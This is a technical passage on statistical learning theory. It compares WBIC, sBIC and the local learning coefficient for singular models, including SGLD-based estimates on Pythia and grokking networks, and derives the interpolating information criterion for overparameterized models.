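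Sampling at many temperatures and calculating the integral above numerically gives the free energy accurately but slowly. Statisticians call this the method of power posteriors. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2016) compared it with WBIC. In an idealized calculation for a normal mean, WBIC had the lower sampling variance if it used exactly the right β. At practical sample sizes, however, $1/\log n$ can be far from the right β. For one data set of 42 observations, the right β was about 0.19, while $1/\log n$ is 0.27.

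WBIC's error depends on the prior. Suppose we estimate the mean of data with variance 1 from 50 observations, using a normal prior with variance $v$ centered on the sample mean. The exact penalty is $\frac12\log(1+nv)$, which is 2.0 nats for $v=1$ and 5.4 nats for $v=1{,}000$. WBIC gives 1.8 and 2.0 nats. It misses nearly all of the increase in the penalty from the wider prior and so overestimates the marginal likelihood. In simulations with 50 observations, Friel and colleagues found that the error grew with the prior variance and that WBIC usually overestimated the marginal likelihood.

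They also compared pairs of regressions on two real data sets, covering the strength of 42 pine specimens and diabetes in 532 women. The Bayes factor in the table is the marginal likelihood of the better model in each pair divided by that of the other, except in the last row, where the narrow prior reverses the order.

| Data and prior | Errors in log marginal likelihood | Reference Bayes factor | WBIC's Bayes factor |
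|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, vague | +1.8 and +1.9 | 4,554 | 4,469 |
| Pine, narrow | −3.8 and −4.6 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Diabetes, vague | +5.8 and +6.4 | 14 | 9.3 |
| Diabetes, narrow | 0.0 and 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

WBIC's average estimates put the models in the right order in every comparison, because its errors were similar for both models in a pair. The diabetes result with the vague prior was unstable, with a standard error of 6.5 over 20 runs. The perfect result in the last row means little. By the paper's formula, that prior is centered on the maximum-likelihood estimate and is far narrower than the data alone would justify. This makes the marginal likelihood almost equal to the maximized likelihood, and nearly every method in the comparison got it right.

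These regressions are regular models. For a singular case, Friel and colleagues simulated mixtures of three Gaussians, with sample sizes of 50 and 1,000. WBIC again tended to overestimate the marginal likelihood compared with power posteriors. However, it ran about eleven times faster than power posteriors on the diabetes data.

### sBIC averages over the possible truths

A table of λ values for a family of models can save us from estimating λ by sampling, but the right entry depends on the true distribution. With known variances, a mixture of two Gaussians has λ = 3/2 if the data come from two components and 3/4 if they come from one. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, checked this by simulating samples of 50 to 100 observations. In theory, twice the log marginal likelihood, measured relative to the true distribution, should fall by 3 for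 each unit of $\log n$ in the first case and by 1.5 in the second. The simulated decreases were 2.98 and 1.62.

Choosing a penalty therefore seems to require knowing the number of components, which is what we want to find out. Fitting the model and looking up λ at the fitted parameters doesn't help, because the fit almost never lands exactly on a simpler model. We would almost always use the largest value and get BIC back.

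Instead, sBIC averages. Let $\lambda_{ij}$ be the learning coefficient of model $i$ when the truth is a typical member of its submodel $j$, and let $m_{ij}$ be the multiplicity. For every such pair, calculate

$$L_{ij}=\hat P_i\,\frac{(\log n)^{m_{ij}-1}}{n^{\lambda_{ij}}},$$

where $\hat P_i$ is the maximized likelihood of model $i$. The approximate marginal likelihood of model $i$ is a weighted average of these values over its submodels, including itself:

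$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}L_{ij}L_j}{\sum_{j\le i}L_j}.$$

The weights $L_j$ are themselves the unknown marginal likelihoods. For the smallest model there is nothing to average, so $L_i=L_{ii}$ and sBIC equals BIC. Each larger model then gives a quadratic equation with one positive solution. The logarithm of that solution is the model's sBIC, so higher is better.

For example, in a comparison of one Gaussian with a mixture of two, with 100 observations and known variances, BIC's penalty for the mixture is always 6.9 nats. sBIC's penalty grows as the mixture fits better. It is 3.7 nats if the mixture's log-likelihood is no higher than the single Gaussian's, 5.3 if it is 5 nats higher, and 6.8 if it is 10 nats higher. BIC selects the mixture only if its log-likelihood is at least 4.6 nats higher, while the threshold for sBIC is 1.8. sBIC is therefore more likely to detect a weak second component,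 but also more likely to accept a spurious one.

Drton and Plummer prove that sBIC differs from the log marginal likelihood of a true model by a bounded amount, and that with enough data it selects the smallest true model. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that ordinary BIC can also recover the right number of factors in factor analysis, under explicit assumptions. It notes that sBIC and WBIC instead target the marginal likelihood.

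### The rank-selection study

The most direct comparison of BIC, WBIC and sBIC is Drton and Plummer's study of reduced-rank regression with 15 inputs, 10 outputs and a true rank of 5. The strengths of the five true components ranged from 1.2 down to 0.4, so the weakest was hard to detect. They simulated 200 data sets at each sample size. With 300 observations, sBIC chose rank 5 for the vast majority of data sets, while BIC chose rank 3 or 4 for nearly all of them. With 1,000 observations, each was wrong only twice, BIC by choosing rank 4 and sBIC by choosing rank 6.

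The ranks that WBIC selected varied more. Drton and Plummer warn against reading much into this, because they used the default prior from Watanabe's code (standard deviation 10) without tuning it. Sampling may also have contributed, since they ran 11,000 steps per fit, while Watanabe ran 250,000 on smaller models.

Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016), in *Discussion of: "A Bayesian information criterion for singular models"*, note that the sBIC paper does not explain why WBIC did worse. They found that WBIC overestimates the marginal likelihood of Gaussian mixtures, and ask whether sBIC avoids this. They also note that WBIC applies more generally, since using it requires no theory about λ.

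Drton and Plummer's factor analysis of six exchange rates, with 143 observations, suggests that sBIC can also represent uncertainty better than BIC. Full Bayesian sampling put the probability of two factors at 0.88 or 0.98, depending on the prior, and the remaining probability on three factors. sBIC's probabilities were closer to these than BIC's, which were too high for two factors.

### Proposals from 2024 and 2025

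*Learning under Singularity* (Liu and Suzuki, 2024) proposes a score, LS, that adds $\lambda\log n$ to the total Bayesian training loss from WAIC. LS does not need the maximum-likelihood fit used in sBIC, which may not exist in a singular model. It also avoids WBIC's growing random error, but only if the exact value of λ is known. If λ has to come from the two-temperature estimate, the random error returns, and Liu and Suzuki conclude that LS and WBIC then perform similarly.

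Liu and Suzuki's experiments don't show that LS ranks models better than WBIC. On two simulated Gaussian mixtures, with two and three components, LS and WBIC at its standard temperature both chose the right number. WBIC failed only when β was ten times the value its definition specifies. The sizes of the two criteria's margins are not comparable, because the published LS scores are about half the WBIC scores in one example and a third in the other, although the criteria have the same leading terms. Liu and Suzuki's bound on λ for mixtures also contains the true number of components, so using it brings back the circularity that sBIC's averaging removes.

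WAIC and WBIC normally need separate sampling runs, because they use different temperatures. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, derive a relation between their expected values:

$$n\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WAIC}]=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WBIC}]-\lambda(\log n-1)+\nu+o(1).$$

Most of the difference comes from the penalty, which is $\lambda\log n$ in WBIC but only $\lambda$ in the expected value of $n$ times WAIC. The term $\nu$ is half the product of $\beta$ and the expected functional variance at WBIC's temperature. Both $\lambda$ and $\nu$ can be estimated from the samples in WBIC's run, so one run can give both criteria and may halve the computation.

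The one-run version is less accurate, with an error bound that grows as $\sqrt{\log n}$ on the scale of $n$ times WAIC. On that scale, two models that both contain the truth differ only by the difference in their λ values. This difference stays fixed as $n$ grows, so the error could hide it. Hayashi and colleagues leave numerical experiments to future work.

### Networks with hundreds of weights, and with millions

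To illustrate the WAIC theorems, Watanabe sampled the posterior of an 18-weight tanh network given 200 training examples, using ten runs of 120,000 steps for each data set. Each step computes the loss on all the training data, whereas ordinary training of a large network rarely makes more than a few hundred passes through its data. The sampler also needs more steps as the number of weights grows, and it has to visit the many separate peaks of a network's posterior.

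Satoh and Nakano, whose AIC and BIC results appeared earlier, also tested WAIC and WBIC. Their largest network had 289 weights. They state that standard samplers "will not work at all" on such networks, and they used the solutions from many training runs in place of posterior samples. The table gives the number of hidden units each criterion chose. The true number was 20, and the largest candidate had 24.

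| Data set and training method | WAIC | Lowest test error, trained as for WAIC | WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, fresh starts | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 inputs, built up | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| 10 inputs, fresh starts | 21 | 23 | 10 |
| 10 inputs, built up | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Satoh and Nakano call WAIC's choice of 24 unsuitable, but WAIC found the size with the lowest test error in three of four cases. WBIC found the true size when each network grew out of a smaller one. But with fresh starts, it chose 24 and 10, where BIC had chosen 18 and 22. The solutions from training runs are not a posterior sample, so Watanabe's theorems do not cover these scores, and changing the training method can change the ranking.

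These appear to be the largest neural networks anyone has ranked by WAIC or WBIC as Watanabe defined them, over the whole parameter space. Tests of sBIC have covered linear networks (reduced-rank regression) but not nonlinear ones.

Even with faster sampling, WBIC would work on a network with a million weights only if λ were far below $n/\log n$. The tempered posterior has an average excess loss of about $\lambda\log n/n$ per example, and the theory requires this to be small. Suppose the network classifies images into ten classes and has 50,000 training examples, so that $n/\log n$ is about 4,600. Suppose also that λ is 10,000, which is only 2% of half the parameter count. The excess loss would be about 2.2 nats per example, while random guessing has a loss of 2.3, so the tempered posterior would consist mostly of networks that had learned almost nothing. WAIC has a similar limit, because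 its derivation requires the log-likelihood of each example to vary little across the posterior.

The prior also becomes a bigger problem. In the normal-mean example, a prior standard deviation of 10 makes WBIC's penalty about 2.3 nats too small for each parameter that the data determine. In a network, an error of this size would favor a model with 1,000 more such parameters by 2,300 nats. It would largely cancel between models of similar size, as in the pine data, but not between small and large networks. The prior affects sBIC only through λ, but it can still change which model sBIC selects. For models that sort observations into unobserved classes, Drton and Plummer show that a prior favoring nearly empty classes lowers λ, and sBIC then tends to select more classes.

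sBIC is also hard to apply when values of λ are missing, because it needs one for every pair of model and possible true submodel. Upper bounds can sometimes replace the missing values. Drton and Plummer's consistency proof requires of the values only that they increase in the right order, and sBIC with bounds found the four components of a binomial mixture from fewer observations than BIC needed. But the proof also assumes that the likelihood ratio between true models stays bounded, and Fukumizu's theorem shows that it doesn't for networks with unrestricted weights. sBIC also needs the maximum likelihood of each candidate model. To find it for mixtures of one-dimensional Gaussians, Drton and Plummer searched from 5,000 random starting points per model.

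Like the marginal likelihood, all three criteria score a whole model, so they cannot distinguish two trained networks with the same architecture, even with unlimited computation. But WBIC's tempered average can be restricted to the neighborhood of one trained network, and the same calculation then estimates that network's local learning coefficient.

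## Estimating the learning coefficient of one trained network

The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a trained network is λ for the region around its weights. Lau and colleagues estimate it by restricting WBIC's tempered average to that region, so two networks with the same architecture and training loss can get different scores.

### Noisy steps from the trained weights

Write $w^*$ for the trained weights. The estimator samples from a tempered posterior with an added pull toward them:

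$$p(w)\propto\exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right\}.$$

The pull stands in for a hard boundary around the neighborhood, which would be difficult to enforce during sampling. Starting at $w^*$, the sampler takes steps of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is stochastic gradient descent with added noise:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t)+\gamma(w_t-w^*)\right]+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t.$$

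Here $L_m$ is the loss on a random batch of $m$ training examples, $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is fresh standard normal noise. If $\bar L$ is the average loss over the steps after an initial settling period, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left[\bar L-L_n(w^*)\right].$$

As in the argument for WBIC, the average excess loss under the tempered posterior is about $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying this excess by $n\beta$ gives an estimate of λ. For example, if $n\beta$ is 30 and the loss rises from 0.1 at the trained weights to an average of 0.5, the estimate is 12.

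Anyone who uses this estimator has to choose:

- the product $n\beta$ (the theory recommends $\beta=1/\log n$)
- the strength of the pull, $\gamma$
- the step size and the batch size
- the number of steps, how many of them to discard, and how many separate chains to run
- the sampler, since there are several variants of SGLD
- the baseline loss, and how many examples to compute it on.

Published work on estimating the learning coefficient covers very different networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested samplers on deep linear networks. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* followed small networks as they learned modular addition.

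| Setting | Deep linear networks | Pythia | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n\beta$ | about 72,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Pull, $\gamma$ | 1 | 300 | 5 |
| Steps per chain | 50,000 | 100 or 200 | 700 |
| Chains | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Curvature that counts for half, $\gamma/(n\beta)$ | 0.000014 | 10 | 0.17 |

The last row comes from a calculation for a quadratic loss. In a direction where the loss has second derivative $h$, the sampled distribution has variance $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$, so the direction adds

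$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. A regular direction should add 1/2. With the Pythia settings, a direction needs a curvature of 10 to add even half of that, and flatter directions add less.

This expression is half of MacKay's count of effective parameters, with $\gamma$ in place of the prior precision. The estimator therefore has the rescaling problem that λ avoids. With $\beta=\gamma=1$, the quadratic calculation gives estimates of 0.08 and 0.45 for the two versions of the rescaled ReLU unit, although they compute the same function and both have an LLC of 1/2.

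The value of $n\beta$ also determines how fine a structure the sampler can detect in the loss landscape. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof of this by Chen and Murfet. For example, the loss $w^4+0.01w^2$ has an LLC of 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. Without any pull, the estimator gives 0.26 at $n\beta=30$, where the $w^4$ term mostly determines the result, and 0.44 at $n\beta=72{,}000$. Urdshals and colleagues used $n\beta=30$ because the theoretical setting did not give stable estimates for their models.

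### Accuracy where the truth is known

Deep linear networks are the main test of accuracy, because their exact λ can be calculated algebraically even when they are large. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on such networks with up to 100 million parameters. However, Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with the smallest LLC among all optimal parameters, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at the parameters they sampled around.

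Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed optimal parameters whose exact LLC they could calculate, and ran five samplers on networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, many of its runs failed numerically. The variants RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD, which adjust each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. In the larger networks, they also ranked pairs of networks correctly by LLC over a wider range.

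The samplers also differ in how easy their failures are to notice. When the step size is too large, RMSProp-SGLD gives estimates orders of magnitude above $d/2$, the theoretical maximum, so the user knows something is wrong. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually. In a test on the attention heads of a four-layer language model, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning. Nobody knows the true values for that model, so they judged the samplers by how stable and consistent their estimates were.

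The errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. At the most degenerate optimal parameters, where the LLC is lowest, plain SGLD gave estimates that were too low. At less degenerate parameters, plain SGLD was accurate, but RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD gave estimates that were too high. All of these errors would exaggerate the difference in LLC between a more and a less degenerate solution of the same network. The estimates might still rank the solutions correctly, but a measured fall in λ during training could be larger than the real one. This comparison used networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact LLC of less degenerate solutions is hard to compute for larger ones.

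No theorem explains why the estimates are as good as they are. Proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum, usually a linear rate. The training loss of an $N$-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when $N \geq 2$. Hitchcock and Hoogland leave open which region a sampling chain effectively covers.

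Deep linear networks also lack a kind of degeneracy that nonlinear networks can have, so the benchmark doesn't test it. The LLC of a deep linear network is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of optimal parameters. In general, this is only an upper bound. The loss $w^4$ has one such direction, which gives a bound of 1/2, but its LLC is 1/4.

### Weights that are not at a minimum

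The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum, but researchers often apply the estimator to checkpoints saved during training, where the loss is still falling. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what happens when the loss is a straight slope with gradient $g$. The samples drift downhill until the pull balances the slope, so their average loss is below the baseline and the estimate is negative:

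$$\hat\lambda=-\frac{(n\beta)^2\|g\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

With the modular-addition settings in the table, a gradient of length 1 would give an estimate of −180. With the Pythia settings, which have a stronger pull, the estimate would be −3. A negative estimate shows that the weights are not at a minimum. A positive estimate can still be far too low, because the slope can subtract a lot while curvature adds more.

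One way to avoid the baseline is to use the variance of the sampled losses, since $(n\beta)^2$ times this variance also estimates λ. But if each loss comes from a small batch, the random choice of examples adds its own variance, which $(n\beta)^2$ then magnifies. Cai's estimator measures the loss at each sampled setting $w_t$ on $N$ separate batches. With $\bar L_t$ for the mean of those $N$ losses and $s_t^2$ for their variance, the estimate from $T$ settings is

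$$\hat\lambda=(n\beta)^2\left[\mathrm{Var}_t(\bar L_t)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{s_t^2}{N}\right].$$

In a test on the loss $u^2$ with artificial noise, the correct value at the chosen step size was 0.55. The uncorrected variance gave 6.8, and the corrected variance gave 0.58.

Cai then trained five small networks to recognize handwritten digits. At each checkpoint, Cai calculated five versions of the estimate from the same sampling runs.

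| Version | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: loss at the checkpoint | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Baseline: lowest loss among the samples | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Baseline: lowest loss among the final checkpoint's samples | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, two versions of the estimate rise and three fall, so the choice of formula determines whether the network appears to become more complex late in training. Batch noise made up 78% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40, and its later decline hid the rise that the corrected version shows.

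The correction doesn't show that the late rise is a change in the LLC. On a straight slope, the variance version gives a value of the same magnitude as the formula above, but positive, so a slope can be mistaken for complexity. The rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and pull strength, but it disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss variation. The correction also doesn't fix sampler errors, such as those caused by a large step size.

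*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume directly, and can avoid the slope by replacing the loss with the KL divergence from the trained network's own outputs. This divergence is zero at the trained weights, so they are always at a minimum. The resulting volume measures how precisely the weights must be specified to preserve the network's behavior, whether or not that behavior fits the data. The paper also argues that a few samples are enough for a reasonable volume estimate, whereas SGLD needs many passes through the data to settle.

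### A code whose length depends on λ

λ also has a meaning in terms of data compression. Suppose that a sender wants to transmit $n$ examples to a receiver who knows the architecture but not the weights. In a two-part code, the sender first describes one distribution from the model, and then sends the examples in a code based on that distribution. A more precise description makes the first part longer and the second part shorter.

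The code of Urdshals and colleagues gives shorter descriptions to distributions that occupy more of the parameter space. Describing a distribution to within a divergence of $\varepsilon$ costs about $-\log V(\varepsilon)$ nats, or $\lambda\log\frac1\varepsilon$ to leading order. Using a slightly wrong distribution adds about $n\varepsilon$ nats to the second part. The total,

$$\lambda\log\frac1\varepsilon+n\varepsilon,$$

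is smallest at $\varepsilon=\lambda/n$. Greater precision than this would cost more in the description than it saves on the data. Urdshals and colleagues prove that such a code can come within

$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1)$$

nats of a code based on the true distribution, where $m$ is the multiplicity. These are the same leading terms as in Watanabe's free energy.

For a million examples, λ = 100 means about 2,000 extra bits. A regular model with 1,000 parameters has λ = 500 and needs about 10,000 extra bits. The proof assumes independent examples, a true distribution that belongs to the model, and probabilities that never fall below some fixed positive level. For language models, Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window as one independent example.

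A less formal argument links the LLC to quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a grid. If the volume of a grid cell must not exceed the volume of parameters within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, then a network with $d$ parameters needs about

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$$

bits per parameter. This predicts that networks with a higher λ need a finer grid.

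### Compressing Pythia

To test this prediction, Urdshals and colleagues quantized Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of grid values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 nats per token. Within each model, this number grew almost linearly with the estimated LLC over a large range of checkpoints. A straight line fitted only to the checkpoints in that range explained at least 98% of the variance ($R^2 \geq 0.98$).

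Other kinds of damage gave weaker results:

- **Cruder quantization.** When the largest weight set the range of the grid, the linear fits were worse.
- **Factorization.** Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones was mostly harder for checkpoints with higher estimates, but the relationship leveled off late in the training of the largest model.
- **Noise.** Checkpoints with higher estimates mostly tolerated less noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. With noise of a fixed size, the pattern was less clear.
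- **Pruning.** The loss changed too irregularly as attention heads were removed for a comparison with the LLC.

The high $R^2$ for quantization is weaker evidence than it looks, because in most of the models both the estimated LLC and the required number of grid values rise during training. Any other quantity that rises smoothly could also fit well. Urdshals and colleagues show that plotting the grid values against the training step gives similar curves. A stronger test would compare checkpoints from different runs after the same amount of training.

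The formula also fails to predict the size of the effect. For a network with a billion parameters, an LLC of 300 and a tolerance of 0.5, it gives 0.0000003 bits per parameter, which no rounding scheme could achieve. The formula leaves out a constant factor in the volume, and at this tolerance that constant must affect the result far more than λ does.

### Grokking

A network groks when it fits its training data early but predicts held-out data well only after much more training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* trained networks with one hidden layer and squared activations to add numbers modulo 53. The main experiment used 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds. Training accuracy quickly reached its maximum. The estimated LLC, computed from training data alone, then rose to a peak and fell as held-out accuracy improved. The timing was similar for other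 data sets, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

A simpler measure, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, also peaked before held-out accuracy improved, and then fell. The two measures diverged only after the network had generalized, when the LLC estimate kept falling while the eigenvalue sum rose. The experiment therefore doesn't show that detecting grokking requires the LLC.

The paper's formulas don't fully explain the fall either. For 1,024 units, they give an LLC of at most 27,136 for the early memorizing solution and 80,896 for a typical late solution that uses every unit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the early one treats the input weights as fixed. Even so, the late value is below 27,136 only if the trained network effectively uses fewer than 344 units. The paper allows for solutions that use fewer units but doesn't derive how many the trained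 networks use.

Training can also move toward a more complex solution. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in the input. When the training data contained an intermediate number of different relationships, the transformers first approximated ridge regression, which also works for new relationships. Later they specialized in the training relationships and became worse at new ones. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between loss and complexity, supported by LLC estimates. In both studies the more general solution is the simpler one. Grokking ends at that solution, but here training continues to a more complex one with lower training loss.

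### Absolute values, training curves and architectures

The evidence supports the absolute values of LLC estimates only for deep linear networks, and even there Hitchcock and Hoogland could tell which step sizes worked because they already knew the true values. The estimates for Pythia models are in the hundreds, although the models have millions to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic. At $n\beta=30$, an estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by an average of 3.3 nats per token during sampling. That is more than six times the rise allowed in the compression experiments, so the samples include badly damaged networks, whereas λ describes networks with almost no excess loss.

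Comparisons within one training run are better supported, because the settings stay fixed and some of the bias should cancel. The grokking result is the clearest example, where the same pattern appeared across many seeds and variations. But Cai's digit networks show that even the direction of a trend can depend on the baseline. A trend is more credible if it persists under different baselines, step sizes and pull strengths, and if the checkpoints are close to minima. For the largest Pythia model, one estimate took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU, so repeating a whole curve at several settings takes a lot of compute.

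Comparisons across architectures have the least support for nonlinear networks. Urdshals and colleagues had to reduce the step size from 0.001 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.000003 for the largest, so differences between the models' estimates also reflect differences in settings. They focus on comparing checkpoints of the same model at fixed settings, because they do not fully understand how the inverse temperature affects the estimates. In the deep linear benchmark, samplers could order networks of different shapes correctly, but the networks in each group varied widely in size. The 10-million-parameter group had 2 to 20 layers and widths from 500 to 2,000, so many pairs had very different true values, which made them easier to order.

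The modular-addition experiments varied the width and kept the settings fixed. The final estimate grew linearly with the number of hidden units, as the theory predicts, although networks of every width generalized. But at 1,024 units the theoretical LLC is 80,896, less than 1% below 81,408, which is half the parameter count. The parameter count alone would have predicted the same linear growth, so the agreement does not show that the estimator measures anything beyond size.

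Choosing between training runs of one architecture is a separate problem. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on images from ten classes and found lower LLC estimates with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, even when training loss was near zero. The estimates can therefore distinguish training methods. They can rank two individual networks only if the difference between their estimates also exceeds the variation across sampling runs and reasonable choices of settings.

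## The interpolating information criterion, for models that fit their data exactly

The interpolating information criterion (IIC) assumes a fixed data set and a model with enough parameters to fit every label exactly, whereas the theorems behind WAIC, WBIC and the local learning coefficient describe a fixed model as the amount of data grows. *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2023) derives the IIC as an approximation to the free energy. Every candidate model has zero training loss, so the score depends on how far the exact fit lies from the peak of the prior and how sensitive the predictions are to the parameters at that fit.

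### Double descent

In the classical picture, error on new data falls as a model grows and then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In double descent, the error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can first fit every training label, and then falls again as the model grows further.

In linear regression, for example, only one coefficient vector fits the labels at the threshold, and its coefficients often have to be huge to reproduce the noise in them. With more inputs there are infinitely many exact fits, and the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest coefficients, becomes much smaller. Suppose we have 100 examples with independent standard normal inputs, and the labels are pure noise with variance 1, so the correct prediction is always zero. The table gives the expected squared distance of the model's predictions from zero on new data, along with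 the expected IIC from the linear formula derived below.

| Inputs | Excess squared error | Expected IIC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | not defined |
| 90 | 10 | not defined |
| 110 | 11 | 1.61 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

With 99 to 101 inputs, the expected error is infinite. Among models past the threshold, AIC and BIC rank the smallest first, even though it is at the error peak. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because any score that adds an increasing function of $d$ to the training loss must rise where the error falls.

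*From Approximation to Emergence* attributes the second descent to falling variance, and warns that double descent does not mean that larger models are generally better. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that exact theory covers linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but that there is still no complete theory of deep networks. The peak between the two descents also depends on more than model size. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which more label noise raised it, and *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025) finds that the loss function affects whether it appears.

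Averaging predictions over parameters can nearly remove the double descent peak. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, compared networks trained by SGD with an ensemble of approximate posterior samples, and only SGD showed a pronounced peak. With random labels, SGD's loss at the peak was about four times the ensemble's. The ensemble's loss stayed near $\log 10$, the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes. Much of the peak therefore comes from relying on a single fitted network. The free energy, which the IIC approximates, describes the averaged predictions.

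### From parameters to predictions

Suppose a model has $d$ parameters $w$ and the training set has $N<d$ labels, counting each output of each example separately. Let $f(w)$ be the vector of $N$ predictions on the training inputs, $G(w)$ its $N\times d$ matrix of derivatives with respect to $w$, and $y$ the vector of labels. The prior is proportional to $e^{-R(w)/\tau}$, where $R$ is a regularizer such as $\frac12\|w\|^2$ and $\tau$ sets the prior's width.

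The first step is to integrate over predictions instead of parameters. Parameter settings with the same predictions have the same likelihood, so we can group them. The coarea formula, a change-of-variables rule for maps into fewer dimensions, gives

$$\int p(y\mid f(w))\,\varphi_\tau(w)\,dw=\int p(y\mid z)\,\varphi^*_\tau(z)\,dz,$$

$$\varphi^*_\tau(z)=\int_{f(w)=z}\frac{\varphi_\tau(w)}{\sqrt{\det G(w)G(w)^{\top}}}\,dS.$$

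Here $dS$ is volume within the set of parameters that predict $z$. The new prior $\varphi^*_\tau$ is the distribution of predictions from a network whose weights we draw at random from the old prior. This change of variables, which Hodgkinson and colleagues call Bayesian duality, replaces a $d$-dimensional problem with an $N$-dimensional one. It also replaces $G^{\top}G$, the matrix that made BIC fail, with the smaller matrix $GG^{\top}$, which can be invertible however large $d$ is.

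As the noise goes to zero, the likelihood $p(y\mid z)$ narrows to a spike at $z=y$, and the marginal likelihood tends to $\varphi^*_\tau(y)$, the model's prior density at the observed labels. Only parameters that fit every label exactly contribute to this limit.

The third step is to concentrate the prior by making $\tau$ small. The integral for $\varphi^*_\tau(y)$ is then mostly from near $w^*$, the exact fit with the lowest $R$. Let $w_0$ be the parameter with the lowest $R$ overall, whether or not it fits. A Laplace approximation within the set of exact fits gives the free energy

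$$F\approx\frac{R(w^*)-R(w_0)}{\tau}+\frac N2\log(2\pi\tau)+\frac12\log\det GG^{\top}+\frac12\log\kappa,$$

with $G$ evaluated at $w^*$. The factor $\kappa$ compares the curvature of $R$ along the exact fits at $w^*$ with its curvature in all directions at $w_0$, using the determinant of the second derivatives in each case.

The order of these limits matters, because if the noise and $\tau$ shrink at the same rate, the result describes a compromise between fit and penalty instead of the best exact fit.

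Finally, choose the $\tau$ that minimizes this expression, which is $2[R(w^*)-R(w_0)]/N$. Substituting it, multiplying by $2/N$ and dropping constants gives the criterion:

$$\mathrm{IIC}=\log[R(w^*)-R(w_0)]+\frac1N\log\det GG^{\top}+\frac1N\log\kappa-\log N.$$

A lower IIC is better. Small differences matter because the IIC is scaled by $1/N$. With 1,000 labels, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to 5 nats of free energy, or a factor of about 150 in the marginal likelihood.

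The last two steps conflict because the approximation needs a small $\tau$, but the data then determine its value. In a linear model with $R=\frac12\|w\|^2$, a typical exact fit at the chosen width has $d/N$ times the squared length of $w^*$. The approximation is still exact in that case because the integral is Gaussian. In a network with 100 times as many parameters as labels, however, the approximation around $w^*$ would have to hold for weight vectors about ten times as long as $w^*$.

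### The prior, sharpness and curvature terms

The first term measures how far we have to move from the prior's peak to fit the data. It takes the place of the training loss in BIC. When all candidates fit perfectly, a model that can do so with small weights scores better than one that needs large weights.

The second term is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of $GG^{\top}$, known as the neural tangent kernel matrix. These are the nonzero eigenvalues of the training loss's Hessian, up to a constant factor, so the term measures sharpness. It uses all of these eigenvalues, while many other measures of sharpness use only the largest. If predictions respond strongly to the parameters, the prior spreads its probability over a wide range of labels, leaving less for the observed labels.

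The curvature term is zero in a linear model with a quadratic $R$, where the exact fits form a flat surface and $\kappa=1$. It can be nonzero when the prediction is a product of two weights, such as $qw$ with label 1 and $R=\frac12(q^2+w^2)$. The exact fits then form the hyperbola $qw=1$, which bends away from the origin at $(1,1)$. At that point, the second derivative of $R$ is 2 along the hyperbola and 1 along a straight line, so $\kappa=2$.

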